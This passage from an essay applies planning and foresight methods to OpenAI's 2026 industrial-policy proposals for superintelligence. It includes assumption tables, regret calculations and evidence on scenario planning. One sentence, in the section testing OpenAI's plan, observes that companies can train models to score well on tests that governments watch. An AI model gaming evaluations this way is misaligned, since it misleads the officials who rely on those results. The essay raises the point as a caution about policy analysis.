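Identifying the assumptions is the first and hardest step, because few organisations write them down. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for choices rather than good intentions. For example, an army that decides to stress attack over defence must believe something about its future wars, and a reader can ask what. A promise to have the highest-quality soldiers reveals nothing, since no army would aim for the worst. Similarly, a government's decision to build ten data centres by 2030 is much better evidence of the future it expects than a promise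 to lead the world in responsible AI.

When the RAND team applied the method to a plan for future Army doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. Among the published examples, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing. One was that America's long-range weapons would work well enough to matter. This is a single case, but it suggests that planners may leave unstated the assumptions that could make a plan fail.

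Dewar also describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 seemed to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback when the consultants pointed this out, but agreed to think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished thinking it through.

The method is useful because it ties each precaution to a particular assumption, so officials know which precautions to revisit when the evidence changes. Its main weakness is that it tests only whether a plan will work. A ministry could carry out a retraining programme exactly as intended while another department's software wrongly refused benefits to thousands of people. Officials using the method would miss this problem because no assumption in the retraining plan would have failed.

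### Values, metaphors and missing people

Three other methods look beyond the plan itself. In one, *vision assessment*, analysts examine a vision directly. John Grin and Armin Grunwald edited a book on the method in 2000, and Grunwald later divided the work into three steps. Analysts first separate a vision's claims about the world from its values. They then evaluate how well evidence supports the claims and who would share the values. Finally, they advise on how to use the vision in public debate and decisions, and may recommend commissioning research or presenting a rival vision beside it.

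Bringing out unstated assumptions is most useful when a statement mixes facts and values. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has argued that access to AI should count as fundamental to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. An economist could test whether people without AI earn less. Whether the state then owes everyone access is a political question, which the comparison with literacy makes easy to overlook.

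Sohail Inayatullah's *causal layered analysis*, which he introduced in 1998, looks for assumptions at four depths. Here is how an analyst might apply it to a warning that AI will destroy office jobs:

- **Litany**, the headline version of the problem: millions of office workers will lose their jobs.
- **Systemic causes**: taxes, wages and competition make it cheaper for employers to buy software than to hire.
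- **Worldview**: people should get their income and their standing from paid work.
- **Myth or metaphor**: history moves through ages, and each one sweeps away the last.

The analyst then replaces something at one of the deeper layers and works back up. If the analyst describes AI as a public utility instead of a new age, the headline problem might become the price of access or the risk of an outage. Replacing the metaphor can reveal risks that adjusting a forecast of job losses would not. The method works best on ideas so familiar that people no longer notice them, such as the inevitability that Barkett found in both Altman's and Amodei's essays. But two analysts could easily find different myths in the same text, and the method offers no way to decide between them.

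Constructive technology assessment, which Arie Rip helped to develop in the Netherlands, involves people from outside the firms and laboratories while a technology is still taking shape. It tries to address a problem David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be, but by the time they are clear, people have invested too much to change it easily.

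Van Merkerk (2007), in *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies*, used a three-step process for "lab-on-a-chip" technology, chip-sized devices that carry out laboratory tests. Participants first received information about the field. Each then built a scenario, in an interview, of how the technology and its users might develop together. Finally, they met in workshops to compare their views. Asking for individual scenarios first is sensible because otherwise a confident engineer who speaks early in a meeting can determine which future everyone discusses.

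Of the four methods, this is probably the best at finding harms that firms don't bear themselves. A fire chief at an early workshop on robotaxis might have asked how to move one that was blocking a fire engine. The chief could have asked this without any theory of visions, but only if invited to the workshop.

### Testing OpenAI's plan for superintelligence

OpenAI released 20 policy proposals in April 2026 to prepare for superintelligence. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) describes a 13-page paper on topics ranging from the tax system to the length of the working day. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and reports more than 400 responses by June.

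A government that adopted OpenAI's proposals would also adopt their assumptions. The table applies Assumption-Based Planning to five claims from the company's newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, and from the long extracts in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The signposts and hedges are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

| OpenAI's claim | What has to be true | A signpost that it is failing | A hedge |
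|---|---|---|---|
| A "transition toward superintelligence" has begun | AI surpasses the best experts within the period a government is planning for | Independent tests show no growth for two years in the length of tasks models can finish | Start new benefits when unemployment rises, not on a fixed date |
| A public fund can give citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" | Profits go to companies the fund can own, and competition doesn't wipe them out | Businesses gain more from AI while developers' profit margins shrink | Keep other benefits independent of the fund's returns |
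| Support can expand "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds" | Statisticians can quickly tell job losses caused by AI from other losses | Employers blame AI for layoffs that official figures link to a recession | Expand support after any sharp rise in unemployment |
| Care and education are "durable, human-centric employment sectors" | People keep paying for human carers and teachers | Schools or care homes that adopt AI cut their staff | Offer wage insurance that workers can use in any sector |
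| Audits can concentrate on "a narrow set of highly capable models" | Few models are dangerous, and auditors can reach whoever controls them | A model that anyone can download becomes equally dangerous | Fund defences that work whoever built the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA |

Fewer of the proposals depend on the first assumption than OpenAI's language suggests. Portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change jobs, would be useful even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. So would effective unemployment insurance and a working system for reporting AI failures to the authorities. Officials could adopt all of these without accepting OpenAI's forecast. The case for a large public wealth fund depends much more on AI producing enormous profits.

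OpenAI's evidence for the transition is also more about what AI can do than how widely it is used. The Decoder summarises OpenAI's claim that AI has gone from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and will soon handle tasks that take months. This describes recent progress reasonably well, but AI could complete month-long tasks in 2028 and still be rare in small firms. The displacement and the profits would then both come later than expected in the plan.

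OpenAI has hedged some of its proposals. It suggests that the wealth fund invest both in AI companies and in the firms that use their products, which would protect citizens if most of the profits went to those firms. It also proposes making existing welfare programmes work properly before adding automatic ones.

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. That rules out a developer's own announcements, since every developer has commercial reasons to report progress. Independent tests and tax records would be safer, although companies can train their models to do well on a test once they know a government is watching it.

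Another assumption appears only when one tries to work out how big the wealth fund might get. OpenAI leaves open how to finance it. Gardels points to an earlier proposal by Altman to tax large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If a company paid by issuing new shares and the fund sold none, then after ten years the fund would own

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%

A government would then be regulating companies in which its citizens held more than a fifth of the shares. A rule that delayed a dangerous model could cut everyone's dividend. The plan therefore assumes that regulators could still restrict these companies despite public pressure to protect the fund. One signpost that this assumption was failing would be a minister citing the fund's value as a reason to relax a rule. As a hedge, the law could forbid regulators to consider the fund's value.

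### What the paper's critics add

Many readers cared more about OpenAI's motives than its assumptions. Fortune quotes critics who called the proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism", and Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, complains of a lack of solid data on how productivity gains are shared. Gardels is much more sympathetic. He advises readers to be wary of the company's self-interest, but considers the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers had produced.

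The most detailed criticism comes from Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, who compares OpenAI's paper with its lobbying in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026). OpenAI now proposes audits and incident reports, but it opposed California's SB 1047 and, according to campaigners, helped weaken the EU's code of practice. Nemitz also points out that OpenAI asks for faster expansion of the electricity grid without offering to disclose how much energy and water its data centres use. OpenAI's paper does not address competition law or data privacy.

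These omissions are more useful to a planner than the charge of hypocrisy. A government that worked only from OpenAI's 20 ideas would have a plan for distributing the profits of a few giant firms but no plan for preventing the market from becoming so concentrated. Assumption-Based Planning might not have revealed this gap, because the wealth fund works well, and may even work better, if the firms are monopolies.

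Nemitz's evidence is uneven, since some of it concerns OpenAI's partner Microsoft rather than OpenAI. A company can also honestly support audits in general while opposing a particular bill. But his argument identifies one more assumption, that OpenAI will still support its proposals when they start to cost it money. *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, by Searchlight, a policy institute that likes many of the redistributive ideas, recommends that lawmakers hold the company to its stated values. An easily observed signpost for this assumption is whether OpenAI's lobbyists back or oppose the first bill that would tax AI profits or make audits compulsory.

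### Choosing a plan without betting on one future

Once officials know what a plan assumes, they still have to decide whether to go ahead with it. Robust planning means looking for a plan that does tolerably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

Suppose a ministry is considering three futures. In the official future, AI quickly replaces office workers. In the second, AI is just as capable but employers are slow to adopt it. In the third, employers adopt it quickly and it proves unreliable. The ministry has three plans:

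- **Plan A** retrains office workers on a huge scale, starting now.
- **Plan B** pays employers to adopt AI.
- **Plan C** starts with a small retraining scheme that expands if unemployment rises.

The table shows invented losses, in billions of pounds, and each plan's "regret". A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss among the three plans in that future.

| | Official future: loss (regret) | Slow adoption: loss (regret) | Unreliable AI: loss (regret) | Largest regret |
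|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 (0) | 9 (8) | 8 (5) | 8 |
| Plan B | 7 (6) | 1 (0) | 6 (3) | 6 |
| Plan C | 3 (2) | 3 (2) | 3 (0) | 2 |

For example, if adoption is slow, the ministry's best choice is plan B, which loses 1. Plan A loses 9, so its regret is 8. Plan C has the smallest maximum regret, and the ministry can work that out without estimating how likely any future is.

An official who is confident about the official future may object that this ignores what they know. They can instead compare expected losses, which weight each loss by its probability. Let p be the probability of the official future, and split the rest equally between the other two:

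Plan A: 1 × p + (9 + 8) ÷ 2 × (1 − p) = 8.5 − 7.5p

Plan B: 7 × p + (1 + 6) ÷ 2 × (1 − p) = 3.5 + 3.5p

Plan C: 3

Plan B always loses more than plan C on this measure. Plan A beats plan C only if

8.5 − 7.5p < 3, so p > 5.5 ÷ 7.5 ≈ 73%

An official who thinks the company's forecast has a 70% chance of being right should therefore still choose plan C. The equal split between the alternatives makes little difference. The forecast would need a 75% chance of being right to justify plan A if slow adoption were the only alternative, and about 71% if unreliable AI were.

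How officials count endorsements can also put them on different sides of the threshold. In the earlier example, an official who treated three companies' forecasts as independent put the probability at 87%, while one who realised the forecasts shared a source put it at 43%. The first official would choose plan A and the second plan C. If the second official's probability was right, the first official's mistake would have an expected cost of about £2.3 billion.

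Real problems have more than three futures, and nobody knows the losses this precisely. RAND researchers use a method called robust decision making, in which a computer tests plans against many simulated futures and looks for the conditions in which each plan fails. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* gives the example of searching for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. People still choose what to simulate, so if a model of the economy has no setting for unreliable AI, running it more times won't produce the third future.

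### Do several scenarios change people's judgements?

All four methods rest on the assumption that seeing more futures improves people's judgement. The psychological evidence on this is mixed, and most of it comes from tests of scenarios rather than of the methods themselves.

People tend to be overconfident. When they give a range that they are 90% sure contains next year's oil price, the true figure falls outside it much more than 10% of the time. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on how scenarios affect such ranges and two on whether people's beliefs were consistent with one another.

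Schoemaker thought that scenarios might help by setting one bias against another. In the conjunction fallacy, people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, which is impossible. Suppose that a wealth fund succeeds only if five things happen: superintelligence arrives, firms adopt it, profits rise, governments tax them and the fund invests well. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of

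0.8^5 ≈ 33%

A detailed, well-told story about the future can feel much more likely than it is. Reading several such stories about different futures may make people less sure of the one they started with, because each can feel likely too. Reading only one can make its future feel more likely without raising that doubt. This fits Carroll's finding that voters who imagined one candidate winning rated that outcome as more likely, and it suggests that an official who reads only a company's vision could end up worse off than one who reads no scenarios at all.

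Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek found in 1996 that scenarios could make people more confident in their forecasts even while the ranges they gave became wider, which indicates more doubt. A facilitator who only asks participants how confident they feel could therefore misjudge the exercise's effect.

The best evidence on experienced planners comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015). In three field experiments, experts judged long-range investments before and after working with scenarios. Contrary to earlier findings, using several scenarios did not raise or lower their confidence overall. Their judgement of an investment became more or less favourable depending on how well it did in the scenario they were considering.

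This is partly encouraging, because it means experts pay attention to a scenario's content. But it also means whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which investments look good. If a workshop considers three futures and AI spreads quickly in all of them, participants will probably leave keener on plan A. A government should worry about that at least as much as about whether its experts are overconfident.

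Van Merkerk's thesis offers one of the few evaluations of constructive technology assessment. It compared four workshop designs, which differed in who attended and how they used the scenarios, and followed up with participants two months later. Van Merkerk also discusses why participants took only limited action as a result. Comparing designs can show which kind of workshop works better, but not what participants would have learned without one.

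No published trial seems to have tested any of these methods on officials planning for AI. Dewar and colleagues admitted in 1993 that no short-term test could prove that a planning method works, and that following a plan over time could do so only if there were a competing plan to compare it with. They settled for asking whether planners found the method useful. That is a weak test, because planners may like a workshop even if it changes nothing.

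### Biased facilitators, company influence and the cost of more futures

People who run these exercises have assumptions of their own. Borup and Konrad quote a research network's complaint that expectations are the "basic stuff" of foresight exercises but that people had "just assumed" they would work out all right. In constructive technology assessment, for example, Van Merkerk aimed to help new technology fit into society, which makes it easier to ask how a device should develop than whether anyone needs it. The work was also part of a Dutch nanotechnology programme whose partners included the electronics company Philips.

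One remedy is to publish the results and invite corrections. Dewar recommends giving newcomers a list with the caveat that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, because people enjoy pointing out what is missing. Another is to have two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 load-bearing assumptions in a plan, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. Together they have found 25. Biologists estimate animal populations from this kind of overlap, and the same formula gives a total of

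20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

So the teams have probably missed about five assumptions. This estimate depends on the teams being independent. If both have read the same company essays, they may overlook the same assumptions, and the true number would then be higher.

Companies could also dominate the workshop, because they know more about the technology than the other participants and can afford to send people. Excluding them would waste that knowledge. Van Merkerk also noticed that participants discussing what an absent party ought to do tended to keep assigning roles to others, whereas a party that was present had to state its own position. An AI company in the room would have to answer a hospital manager's question about who pays for a faulty model. The organisers can limit the company's influence by having other participants choose the futures before it joins.

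Companies may also run the discussion themselves. OpenAI announced a workshop in Washington to discuss its proposals, along with research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models. The grants are for work that "builds on" these and related ideas. Some of the money may well go to critics, but a researcher who wants to study a future without superintelligence would find it harder to write an application that fits those terms.

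Lack of time is a more ordinary obstacle. Scearce and Fulton advise against scenario work when a problem is too urgent for reflection or when leaders want to keep things as they are. They also describe a group of charitable funders who fitted an exercise into three hours by having the scenarios prepared beforehand. A busy ministry could reasonably do the same, provided it doesn't take the scenarios from the companies whose vision it wants to test.

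The ministry's three plans can be used to estimate roughly how much time an exercise is worth. If the official future has a 60% chance, the expected loss is £4 billion under plan A and £3 billion under plan C, so an exercise that moved the ministry from A to C would be worth about £1 billion. If the chance is 80%, plan A is the better choice and the exercise would save nothing. Officials should therefore spend most time on expensive plans that they are only fairly confident about.

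Adding more futures can also make a decision worse. Suppose someone at the workshop proposes a fourth, very unlikely future in which plans A and B each lose 2 and plan C loses 12. Plan C's largest regret jumps from 2 to 10, while A's stays at 8 and B's at 6. Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret now means choosing plan B, which pays employers to adopt AI, because of a future that may have a 1% chance. Expected losses barely change. If the official future has a 60% chance and the other two original futures have 19.5% each, plan C still has the lowest expected loss, at about 3.1, compared with 3.9 for A and 5.6 for B.

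Officials can guard against this by working out both measures and looking closely at any future for which the two differ. They shouldn't drop a future merely because it seems unlikely, since the official future makes other futures seem unlikely. Dewar opens his book with American officers in 1940 listing events that could lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea without considering it.
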